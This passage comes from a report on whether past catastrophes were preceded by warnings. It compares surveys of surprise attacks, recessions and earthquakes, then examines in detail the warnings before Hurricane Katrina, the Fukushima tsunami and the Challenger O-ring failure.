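In about four-fifths of the strategic surprises, the attacker used deception, such as fake troop movements or planted rumours. A true warning of an attack usually arrives together with false ones that the enemy has designed to look more convincing. Storms and equipment failures involve no such deception, so results from war may not apply to other kinds of disaster.

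False alarms also did some damage, though less often than one might expect. Whaley counted them before 17 of 102 surprise attacks, large and small, and before 3 of 61 operations that surprised nobody. In at least five of the 17, some informants had been right, but the attacker then postponed. Several excellent spies lost credibility because of such postponements shortly before they sent the correct date. Whaley's figures on postponements match those Grabo cites.

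Scholars who have compared the wars since 1939 similarly argue that most of the major ones began with a surprise attack, and that the victims usually had substantial evidence it was coming. They think collecting more intelligence would help less than getting politicians to respond to what they already have. But that evidence can consist of troop movements and intercepted messages, which, like a stuck gauge, are signs rather than explicit warnings.

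### Recessions

Economists publish forecasts on a fixed schedule, so one can count their failures as well as their successes. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) did this for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defined a recession as a year in which a country's output fell, and found 153. It counted a "consensus" forecast of negative growth as a warning, where the consensus is the average of many private forecasts.

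| When the forecast was made | Recessions predicted, out of 153 | Recessions predicted that didn't happen | Warning rate | Alarm accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 3% | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 9% | 44% |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | 55% | 76% |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | 77% | 78% |

The last two columns are calculated from the counts. For instance, in April of the year before, forecasters predicted 13 recessions and got 5 right, which is 38%. This calculation isn't possible for the other surveys because they omit the number of warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

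The private forecasters almost never predicted a recession a year ahead, and by the time most of them predicted one, it had usually started. The International Monetary Fund did no better, predicting 6 of 153 recessions by April of the year before. In a separate count reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), the economist Andrew Brigden found that since 1988 the Fund had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead. Short-range forecasts are better. The St. Louis Fed's *Can Economists Predict Recessions?* (2023) analyzed 55 years of American data and found that forecasts one quarter ahead were fairly accurate, though still very uncertain.

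The forecasters had some idea that something was wrong. By October of the year before, they had lowered their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but rarely by enough. Perhaps they held back because wrongly predicting a slump would hurt their reputations more than rightly predicting one would help. But they underestimated booms in much the same way, which An and colleagues take as some evidence that the forecasters lacked information more than incentives.

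Individual forecasters may have warned of the other 97% of recessions, because the 3% rate is based on average forecasts. If nineteen forecasters expect growth of 2% and one correctly expects a fall of 4%, the consensus is growth of 1.7%, and the one correct warning isn't counted. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of a recession will also usually publish a positive number. The rate would surely be much higher under Whaley's standard, which counts any more or less specific warning. Most recessions are also much milder than a catastrophe.

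### Deadly earthquakes

Seismologists publish maps of how strongly the ground is likely to shake, though they can't predict the date of an earthquake. Engineers and planners use the maps to decide how strong buildings must be. Wyss, Nekrasova and Kossobokov (2012) explain the standard method in *Errors in expected human losses due to incorrect seismic hazard estimates*. Mapmakers estimate how often large earthquakes happen by extrapolating from the frequency of small ones. They then calculate the level of shaking that each place has a 10% chance of exceeding within 50 years.

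Wyss and his colleagues compared the world map with recent disastrous earthquakes and found that death estimates based on it were too low by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. Vladimir Kossobokov and two other seismologists reported in *Reality Check* (Eos, 2015) that the shaking exceeded the map's estimates in all 88 earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more between 1990 and 2009, and in the 12 deadliest earthquakes between 2000 and 2011, which together killed more than 700,000 people. None of these earthquakes was preceded by a warning, if a warning means a map that showed the full danger.

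Even a perfect map would do badly on this test. If the mapped level has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, shaking should exceed it at about 2.5% of places in any twelve-year period (1 − 0.9^(12/50)). Most of those places will be close to the largest earthquakes, which is where Kossobokov and his colleagues looked. A fairer test would check whether shaking exceeded the mapped level at about 2.5% of all places on the map, including those where nothing happened.

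The size of the errors is harder to excuse. Kossobokov and Nekrasova examined the 60 earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more that struck after the map came out in 1999, in *Global Seismic Hazard Assessment Program maps are erroneous*. In half of them, people relying on the map would have expected light or moderate effects but got significant or even total destruction. Kossobokov is not a neutral judge, because he favours a competing method that models specific earthquakes instead of calculating probabilities. He was still arguing against the standard maps at a Moscow seminar in March 2026, according to Kudryavtseva (2026).

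A map that shows too little danger can be worse than no map, because people build according to it. Even when a map understated the danger, someone else may have warned of it. A local geologist, for example, may have written about a dangerous fault that the mapmakers underrated. These studies didn't look for such people.

### Can the results be combined?

The surveys differ in almost every respect that affects the answer.

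| Study | Cases and how the researchers chose them | What counts as a warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coughlan de Perez and colleagues | 12 weather disasters, by deaths or cost | A weather forecast | Warning in all 12, or 10 on a strict count |
| Turner | 84 British accidents with an official report | Signs that people missed or misread | Signs build up before disasters; no warning rate |
| Whaley | 61 strategic surprise attacks, all he knew of | Any "more-or-less specific" warning | Warning in all 61 |
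| An and colleagues | 153 recessions, all in 63 countries over 23 years | An average forecast of falling output, in April of the year before | Warning in 5 |
| Eos | 88 earthquakes, all of magnitude 7.5 or more over 20 years | A map estimate at least as high as the actual shaking | Warning in none |

Adding up the cases would be a mistake, because the total depends heavily on the date by which a recession forecast had to appear. With forecasts from April of the year before each recession, the storms, attacks and recessions together had 78 warnings in 226 cases, or 35%. With forecasts from October of the recession year, they had 191, or 85%. Recessions also dominate the total because there are so many of them.

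The surveys suggest that someone usually warns of a danger that builds over days or weeks while professionals watch for it, such as a cyclone or an army massing at a border. Warnings a year ahead are rare, at least from the average economist. This pattern fits weather and war reasonably well, but it is little guide to dangers that nobody has the job of watching.

None of the surveys shows how often catastrophes in general are preceded by warnings. That would take a random sample of all catastrophes, with the warnings before each one graded. The European Environment Agency's case studies of new technologies don't do this, and no other published study seems to. Researchers would need a list of catastrophes from many fields, selected by the size of the harm. They would have to search equally hard for warnings of each one, including the obscure ones, and decide in advance what counts as a general,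 mechanism or actionable warning. To estimate how accurate warnings are, they would also need to include occasions when no catastrophe happened. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues ask other researchers to take a step in this direction by comparing past disasters with non-disasters.

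## How well were Katrina and Fukushima predicted?

Hurricanes and tsunamis recur, and people have recorded them for centuries, so they should be among the easier disasters to foresee. Journalists, scientists and emergency planners described a flooded New Orleans years before Katrina, but hardly anyone foresaw that some of the city's floodwalls would collapse before the water reached their tops. In 2008, engineers working for the operator of the Fukushima plant calculated that a tsunami could flood the plant. Japanese judges have since disagreed about whether that result was reliable enough to require action.

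### New Orleans under water

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, and levees, floodwalls and pumps keep it dry. In October 2001 Mark Fischetti wrote in *Drowning New Orleans*, a Scientific American article, that a major hurricane could put the city under 20 feet (6 metres) of water and kill thousands. In June 2002 the local newspaper, the Times-Picayune, ran *Washing Away*, a series by John McQuaid and Mark Schleifstein. They explained how a hurricane could drive water over the levees and into the city, where it would be trapped. They also warned that about 100,000 residents had no transport of their own and might be unable to leave.

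In July 2004 FEMA and Louisiana officials spent five days working through an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam. According to FEMA's announcement at the time, Pam had winds of 120 miles per hour and a surge that topped the levees, and it destroyed more than 500,000 buildings. The planners expected over 60,000 deaths, many times more than Katrina caused. They predicted much more accurately that officials would face a flooded city and have to rescue and shelter a large number of people.

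The articles did not predict a date, but they identified the city, the route the water might take and the people it would trap. The Hurricane Pam exercise went further and was an actionable warning, at least for rescue and transport, because it presented the problem to the responsible officials thirteen months before Katrina. The officials did not ignore it and began writing a plan, but the plan was still a draft when Katrina arrived.

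The forecasts in the final days before Katrina were also good. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a report by a US House of Representatives committee, found that officials had 56 hours' notice that most of New Orleans would very probably flood. On the morning of 28 August, the day before landfall, the local National Weather Service office warned that most of the area would be "uninhabitable for weeks, perhaps longer". Mayor Ray Nagin ordered a mandatory evacuation that morning, 19 hours before landfall by the committee's count.

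The forecast for Katrina was better than the response, as in most of the storms that Coughlan de Perez and colleagues studied. Most people with cars got out, but the committee estimated that about 70,000 people remained in the city. Knabb, Rhome and Brown wrote in the National Hurricane Center's report that about 1.2 million people along the Gulf coast had been under some kind of evacuation order, though they didn't know how many had left. The centre long put the death toll at 1,833, but in 2023 it lowered that to 1,392, including 520 people killed directly by the storm.

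### The floodwalls

Three days after Katrina made landfall, President George W. Bush said in a television interview, "I don't think anybody anticipated the breach of the levees." Taken literally, this was wrong, because hours before the storm struck, analysts at a federal modelling centre had told the Department of Homeland Security that a hurricane of Category 4 or above would probably cause severe flooding or breach the levees. However, the analysts were thinking of a storm too large for the defences, whereas some of the floodwalls failed under a load they should have withstood.

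The Army Corps of Engineers, which had designed the system, set up a task force to investigate. It found that at 46 of the 50 major breaches, water had flowed over the top and eroded the defences. At the other four, on three of the city's canals, the foundations failed before water overtopped the walls. On the 17th Street Canal, the rising water pushed the wall back and opened a gap between it and the earth on the canal side. Water filled the gap and pressed on the wall lower down, and the whole section slid on soft clay. A separate team led by engineers at Berkeley disagreed about which layer of soil had slid but agreed that the wall had failed before water overtopped it.

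The closest thing to a warning about how the floodwalls would fail came from Pittman Construction, a contractor that worked on the 17th Street Canal in the 1990s. NBC News reported in 2005 that Pittman had told the Army Corps of Engineers that the soil and foundations were not strong enough. The company wanted extra money because the walls had shifted during construction, and a judge rejected its claim in 1998. Pittman doesn't seem to have predicted that the wall would fail in a flood, but an engineer who took its complaint seriously would have had reason to test the soil again.

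Those four breaches out of 50 mattered because the canal breaches let the lake drain into the middle of the city. The warnings of overtopping were good enough for planning an evacuation, since people have to leave however the water gets in, but they were much less useful to engineers. Building the canal walls higher, the obvious answer to overtopping, would not have strengthened the weak clay underneath. New Orleans therefore had an actionable warning of the flood but, at best, a badly garbled warning about some of the walls.

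### Tsunamis on the Fukushima coast

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the local height of the 1960 tsunami from Chile. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) describes how the company cut a natural bluff from about 30 metres high to 10 metres, partly to make it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater. In 2002, TEPCO raised its tsunami estimate to 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers.

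There was evidence of much larger waves. In 869 the Jōgan tsunami struck the coast around Sendai. A 1974 catalogue already listed it as especially strong and referred to 19 earlier studies. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) reports that researchers later found sediment layers left by such waves and concluded that huge tsunamis had flooded the region about once every thousand years. This general warning established that the coast was dangerous, but not how high the water might rise at the plant, some way to the south.

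In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term assessment of earthquakes off north-eastern Japan. The part that later mattered for Fukushima was about "tsunami earthquakes", which raise larger waves than their shaking would suggest. The seismologists treated the sea floor beside the Japan Trench, from Sanriku in the north to Bōsō near Tokyo, as a single zone. They judged that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere in it, including off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. They put the probability of such an earthquake somewhere in the zone at roughly 20% within 30 years.

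According to a Tokyo High Court judgment on the Courts of Japan website, the Cabinet Office's disaster planners had doubts from the beginning and would have preferred the Headquarters not to publish the assessment. They thought the data were too thin to justify heavy spending, and had a sentence about the limits of the figures added to the preface. In 2003 the Headquarters graded its own confidence in the assessment on a scale from A (high) to D (low), giving an A for the earthquake's size but a C for both its location and its likelihood.

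Seismologists surveyed in 2004 were more favourable to the assessment. On average, they gave a weight of 0.6 to the view that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench, and 0.4 to the view that they would not happen off Fukushima. So the assessment was disputed, but hardly a fringe opinion.

### The calculation of 15.7 metres

In 2008 TEPCO was rechecking its plants against new safety guidelines. A subsidiary applied a model of the 1896 Meiji Sanriku earthquake, whose tsunami had killed 22,000 people further north, to the sea floor off Fukushima, as the 2002 assessment implied one could. Using the civil engineers' method, it calculated that the tsunami would reach its highest level, 15.7 metres, at the southern edge of the site. Water would have stood 5.7 metres deep there, on ground at the same height as the ground around reactors 1 to 4.

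Press accounts sometimes merge the government's 2002 assessment with TEPCO's 2008 calculation. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, for example, attributes a possible tsunami of up to 15.6 metres to the assessment. That height at the plant came from TEPCO's calculation. For the assessment, seismologists had estimated where an earthquake might happen, how large it might be and how likely it was. The mistake makes it look as though the government had told TEPCO in 2002 that its plant would flood.

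The specialist literature is confusing too. Acton and Hibbs link the 2008 result of over 15 metres to a repeat of the 869 earthquake, but according to the court record, it came from the 1896 model. Synolakis and Kânoğlu give 8.4–10.2 metres for the calculation based on the assessment, probably because they cite heights at the shore, before the water ran up the slope. They list the calculation based on the 869 tsunami separately.

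| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | The 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | The civil engineers' new method | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | The 1896 earthquake, moved off Fukushima | 9.3 m in front of reactors 1–4; 15.7 m at the southern edge |
| 2008 | A model of the 869 tsunami | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | New data on the sea floor and tides | 6.1 m |
| March 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 m near the shore; 14–15 m over much of the site |

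### From the engineers to the executives

On 10 June 2008, TEPCO's tsunami engineers spent more than an hour and a half presenting the result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. According to the High Court's judgment, the figure astonished everyone in the room. The engineers estimated that keeping the water out would require either a wall about 10 metres high, built on ground 10 metres above sea level, or a lower wall combined with an offshore breakwater. They wanted Muto to approve protective measures.

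They were less confident than the number suggests. The lead engineer conceded that nobody had given clear grounds for the 2002 assessment, but said it couldn't be ruled out scientifically. His main argument was that experts who would review the plant's safety wanted the assessment included, so the company would not get through the review without it. Other operators were divided. Japan Atomic Power was basing its work on the assessment, while Tohoku Electric planned to ask experts whether it could leave the assessment out.

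Muto asked for more information, including what permits a breakwater would need. The Asahi Shimbun's *'Angry' court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs' inaction* describes how he decided in July to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers examine the estimate instead of starting work, and how his superior Ichiro Takekuro agreed in August. In February 2009 TEPCO's chairman and president heard at a meeting that a tsunami of about 14 metres could hit the plant. The company did not report the 2008 results to the nuclear regulator until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

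People also disagree about whether the executives once accepted the engineers' plans. *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, describes measures that executives approved and then delayed and rejected. A manager told prosecutors that participants at a meeting of senior executives in February 2008 had accepted a plan to deal with tsunamis. The High Court didn't believe him. It found that the meeting's slides mentioned a new estimate of 7.7 metres or more, but that the minutes recorded no discussion of it.

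In a 2004 study, the same TEPCO subsidiary also estimated the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at reactor 4 at slightly under 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 2,500 over 40 years. If the estimate was right, the plant was already safe against the once-in-10,000-years events that operators should consider under international guidance, according to Acton and Hibbs. But the method was still experimental, and the sediment suggested that very large tsunamis struck the wider region about every thousand years.

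The 2008 calculation was clearly a mechanism warning, because it showed water flooding the ground where the reactor buildings stood. It reached people with the power to act nearly three years before the disaster. They considered it and chose to study it further, so it was "ignored" only in the broad sense that no adequate protection followed.

### Was the accident foreseeable?

Synolakis and Kânoğlu, two tsunami researchers, call the Fukushima accident preventable. They argue that good practice is to assume that the largest known earthquake in a region can strike anywhere along its coast, an idea the Japanese seismologist Ando had published decades earlier. TEPCO instead relied on an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5, and still did in November 2010, when it presented a tsunami height of 5.7 metres at a symposium. The two researchers also find it incomprehensible that the company had put so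 many emergency generators in basements.

Koketsu (2016), in *Scientific aspects of the Tohoku earthquake and Fukushima nuclear accident*, took the opposing view that the disaster was scientifically unforeseeable. He found that every earlier assessment had failed to anticipate the earthquake and its tsunami. The earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and released about 16 times as much energy as one of magnitude 8.2 would. But he also noted that the 2008 calculation had shown waves higher than the ground at the plant, and he thought operators should prepare even on the basis of such results.

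The two positions are closer than they sound. Koketsu is right that seismologists were wrong about the earthquake, but a plant needs protection against water rather than against an earthquake's magnitude, and the calculation got the height of the water roughly right. This was partly luck, because the calculation assumed a much smaller earthquake than the one that struck. Acton and Hibbs also call the accident preventable, but they say only that better practice "might" have led people to predict the scale of the tsunami, because warning signs are much easier to pick out afterwards.

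The Onagawa nuclear plant, further north, is the best evidence that an operator could have done better. It was closer to the source of the earthquake and was hit by waves of about 13 metres. When Tohoku Electric was planning the plant in 1968, a committee of civil engineers interviewed local people and estimated from the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 that waves there would reach about 3 metres. The committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, and although it didn't know how high those had been locally, it chose a site level of 14.8 metres.

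Onagawa's planners had only a general warning, but it was enough because building on higher ground protects against a large wave from any source. The margin was thin, though. The earthquake lowered the site by a metre, to 13.8 metres, and some water still got into a basement through a pump conduit. A slightly larger tsunami could have made Onagawa a second example of a failure to prepare.

Luck also affects the comparison, as the Tokai plant south of Fukushima shows. Its operator finished a new wall around part of its seawater pumps on 9 March 2011, two days before the tsunami. Two of the plant's three emergency generators survived and kept the reactor cool.

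### The courts

TEPCO's shareholders sued former executives on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.321 trillion yen to cover compensation for victims, decontamination and dismantling the plant. The judges held that the 2002 assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" because leading experts had compiled it, and that the 2008 calculation was also reliable. They called Muto's decision to wait for another study extremely irrational. In their view, TEPCO could have avoided the accident by making the main buildings and equipment watertight, which would have taken about two years.

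The Tokyo High Court reversed the decision on 6 June 2025. According to Newsday (2025), its judges did not think the assessment was pressing enough to require immediate measures, and found it understandable that the executives had felt no urgency. The two courts worked from largely the same documents but disagreed about how much confidence the assessment deserved and how much confidence a director needs before having a duty to act. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, but no ruling appears to have been reported as of early December 2026.

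Residents and evacuees also sued the state for failing to make TEPCO protect the plant. The Supreme Court rejected their claims three to one in June 2022, according to JAIF, a nuclear industry body. The main issues were whether the assessment was reliable and whether the government could have prevented the accident. Lower courts have followed that ruling. *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Justice, summarises a Tokyo High Court judgment that left open whether the assessment had made the tsunami foreseeable. The judges held that the state was not liable either way because nobody had shown that an order to TEPCO would have averted the accident. That judgment and seven other High Court rulings became final on 22 January 2026, according to *今回御報告する訴訟の一覧* (2026), a list of cases from Japan's science ministry, MEXT.

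Whether the 2008 calculation was an actionable warning depends partly on which protective measure is considered. The calculation predicted that the water in front of reactors 1 to 4 would reach 9.3 metres, just below ground level, and that the serious flooding would be at the northern and southern ends of the site. A wall built only at those ends might not have stopped the real tsunami. Watertight doors would have helped wherever the water came from, which makes the District Court's finding about them important.

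In September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 plaintiffs but did not hold the government responsible, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). In October TEPCO also lost a case at the Sendai High Court, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). These awards don't settle whether TEPCO should have foreseen the tsunami, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator compensate accident victims even if it was not at fault.

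The criminal case ended on 5 March 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro. The former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the previous October. In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, a commentary on the decision, the legal scholar Maeda (2025) explains that the prosecution argued that the executives should have shut the plant down until protection was ready, not that TEPCO could have finished a seawall in time. The lower court had reasoned that such a drastic step required strong grounds for expecting a tsunami above 10 metres, and the Supreme Court agreed that the assessment did not provide them. The acquittals therefore don't show that a cheaper precaution would have been unreasonable.

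In a separate opinion, Justice Kusano agreed with the acquittals but thought the prosecution might have had a case if it had charged the executives with failing to report the 2008 calculation promptly to the government. Reporting it would have given the regulator more than two years to decide what to do, without requiring a wall or a shutdown.

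## Were failures of new technologies predicted as well as natural disasters?

In the best-documented cases, people who warned about a new technology identified what would go wrong, sometimes years ahead, and more precisely than anyone had for the New Orleans floodwalls. They could rarely give a convincing estimate of how likely it was. TEPCO's engineers could argue from tsunamis that had struck Japan in 869 and 1896, but a new machine or chemical has no such record, because it has not failed before or has not been in use long enough for the harm to appear. People who worry about one have to argue from theory, laboratory tests, near misses or the first few victims.

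### The booster joint

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built them from stacked steel segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each "field joint" between segments, and putty kept the burning gas away from the rings. According to the 1986 account of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), gas was meant to push on the putty at ignition and compress the air behind it, which would force the first ring into the gap between the metal parts. If the first ring failed, the second was supposed to seal the gap in the same way.

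A test in 1977 exposed a flaw in this design. Under pressure, the metal parts bent away from each other instead of together, widening the gap just when the rings had to fill it. The rubber had to spring back fast enough to follow the metal. Thiokol later estimated that the second ring was a good backup until 170 milliseconds after ignition, but had only a slight chance of sealing after 330 milliseconds.

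Cold mattered because it makes rubber hard and slow to spring back. In 1985 Thiokol's engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, roughly as the joint would move. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it still had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test.

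The first warning about the mechanism of the Challenger accident came eight years earlier and concerned the seal in the booster joint, not cold. In January 1978 a memo by Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall center, called a proper seal "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". His branch chief signed it and sent a sharper memo a year later. The commission that investigated the accident found no reply to either. In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the joint's second O-ring was not a dependable backup and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, but NASA waived that requirement for the joint in March 1983.

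Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, became alarmed in January 1985, after a launch with the booster joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest until then. Hot gas had got past the first sealing ring in two field joints and blackened the grease behind it. On a warm day in April, the first ring in one of the nozzle joints, lower down the booster, never sealed, and the gas damaged the second. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund. He warned that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a dedicated team to fix the problem. The manager of applied mechanics also put his name to the memo, according to a copy at the Online Ethics Center.

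This was an actionable warning, but Boisjoly based it on the April flight, so it was not a prediction that cold would destroy a shuttle. Lund announced a task force three weeks later, but the shuttles kept flying. By October the task force's members complained that they couldn't get the help they needed, and one engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!".

### The night before the launch

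On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the Florida launch site to fall as low as 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Thiokol's engineers calculated that the O-rings would be at about 29°F at launch, and that evening they presented their concerns to NASA by telephone conference. Boisjoly writes in *Telecon Meeting* that they had less than an hour to prepare fourteen charts. They recommended not launching unless the rings were at 53°F or warmer.

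The engineers who opposed launching Challenger had good evidence that cold made the O-rings slower to seal, and the most soot had got past the first ring on the coldest flight. But they could not say at what temperature a joint would fail, or how likely one was to fail the next morning. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Somebody pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that there had been much less of it.

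Some test results seemed to favour launching. Four test motors had fired with their rings at 47 to 52°F without gas getting past them, and rings had sealed in a laboratory rig at 30°F. The engineers had reasons to discount both results. Before the test firings, technicians had repaired holes in the putty, which they could not do on a real booster, and the laboratory rig was a solid block of metal that didn't bend the way a joint did.

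Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said the shuttle might not fly until April if 53°F became the limit. His objection had some basis, since 53°F was just the temperature of the coldest flight so far, and after that flight Thiokol itself had called the damage "not desirable but … acceptable". George Hardy, another NASA manager, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

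Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. The company's senior vice-president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives made the final decision without the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead.

Before a normal launch, the contractor had to show that the booster was ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, Thiokol had to show that it wasn't: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The engineers could never have met that standard, since even a very dangerous joint will usually hold. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, made a better argument, which didn't require proof that the joint would fail. He told NASA that he didn't believe anyone had fully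 qualified the booster for use even at 40°F, and that he couldn't see how NASA could accept a recommendation to fly below that.

### What the flight records showed

The participants in that night's discussion compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage. These ranged from 53 to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission found that a pattern appears when flights without damage are included.

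| Flights with damage | Joint at 63°F or below | Joint at 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| Field joints, all 24 flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 |
| Field joints, only the 15 flights after a change in the leak test | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
| Field or nozzle joints, all 24 flights | 4 of 4 | 10 of 20 |

The first row is the Commission's count, and the other two are calculated from its list of flights. (One of the 20 warm flights could not be checked for damage because its boosters sank.) The second row addresses a rival explanation, that leak tests caused the damage. Before each flight, technicians blew air into the joints to check for leaks, and from early 1984 they used a higher pressure on the field joints, which made holes in the putty. All four cold flights came after that change, but they still did much worse than the warm flights tested at the higher pressure. If temperature had made no difference,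 the chance that all four would be among the six damaged flights would be about 1% (55/5,005). The third row is less favourable to the engineers, because nozzle joints were often damaged in warm weather too.

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, three statisticians, published a fuller analysis in 1989, which a University of Waterloo course uses to show the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. They used the 23 earlier flights whose boosters could be inspected, and a method called logistic regression. It assumes that the probability of damage, p, depends on the temperature, T, as

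log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bT,

and finds the values of a and b that best fit the flights. They estimated that a launch at 31°F, the joint temperature that the Commission gives for Challenger, had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic failure of a field joint. At 60°F (16°C) the chance was at least 2%.

These estimates support the engineers, but the coldest earlier flight had been 22 degrees warmer, so the figure for 31°F assumes the curve keeps its shape well below the temperatures in the data. The statisticians also knew from the accident that temperature was the variable to study. If 13% was about right, Challenger was likely to survive the launch, and Boisjoly's warning would then have been seen as a false alarm. Waiting until the rings reached 60°F would have greatly reduced the danger, but the remaining risk would still have been higher than most airline passengers would accept.

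### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors to estimate the risk of losing a shuttle. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

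Twenty-four successful flights could not settle the disagreement, because that result was likely under either estimate. The chance of that many flights without a loss was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, if the engineers were right, and almost 100% if the managers were.

Earlier solid-fuel rockets did provide a reference class, however. A range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature design, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. The shuttle used two boosters, which doubled the risk per launch. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets carried no people, and argued that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135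 flights, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate than to the officials'.

So a new technology may have no failure record even when similar technologies do. Nobody could have used the count of rocket failures to predict which part would break, but it should have made an estimated failure risk of 1 in 100,000 very hard to believe.

### How damage came to seem normal

The Rogers Commission put much of the blame on poor communication. Two senior shuttle programme officials, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, did not know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch. The launch director said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds "to accommodate a major customer". NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the verdict as a failure to prevent "a predictable accident".

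From the Commission's report, the Challenger launch first looked to the sociologist Diane Vaughan like a case of "amoral, calculating managers", she told Columbia Magazine for *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. But in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she came to see it as a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. She called the process behind it the "normalization of deviance", in which people find something that should not be happening, explain it, and accept it. They then come to regard it as normal, so the next, slightly worse case seems acceptable too.

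The history of the O-rings fits this description closely:

- The designers expected that hot gas would never touch the rings.
- In November 1981 gas ate 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into a ring. NASA didn't discuss it at the review before the next flight.
- In early 1984 more rings were damaged. Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory. NASA accepted this margin of about 5%.
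- In April 1985 the ring that never sealed lost 0.171 inches. Mulloy imposed a formal restriction on further launches, and then waived it before every flight.

By January 1986, managers were saying that the space shuttle's O-rings had a safety factor of three, because gas had eroded them to only a third of the depth at which they would fail. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The designers had not intended the beam to crack at all, so the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

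Vaughan also thought that knowledge was scattered across the organisation, so she and the Commission agree about much of what happened. The Commission described the gradual acceptance of damage, and said that NASA and Thiokol took growing risks because they "got away with it last time". They disagree about how much it would have helped to communicate better. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the history of damage to the rings. The Commission found the briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, but the briefing also concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and headquarters did. This favours Vaughan's account of the years before the accident. Poor communication explains the final night better, although the officials who said they would have stopped the launch said so after they knew the outcome.

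In Vaughan's account, managers read the reports, discussed them at formal reviews and decided that the damage was tolerable, so "ignored" is a poor description of how they treated most of the warnings. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) reports that she found the same pattern in the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, after NASA had grown used to foam breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the wing. But she studied both cases because a shuttle was lost, which is again selection on the outcome.

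### Harms that take decades

Unlike a booster joint that fails in seconds, a dangerous dust or chemical may take decades to kill. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected 14 histories of environmental and health hazards. It dates the first reports of injuries from radiation to 1896, and the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. A second volume in 2013 added cases such as leaded petrol and mercury poisoning in Minamata, Japan.

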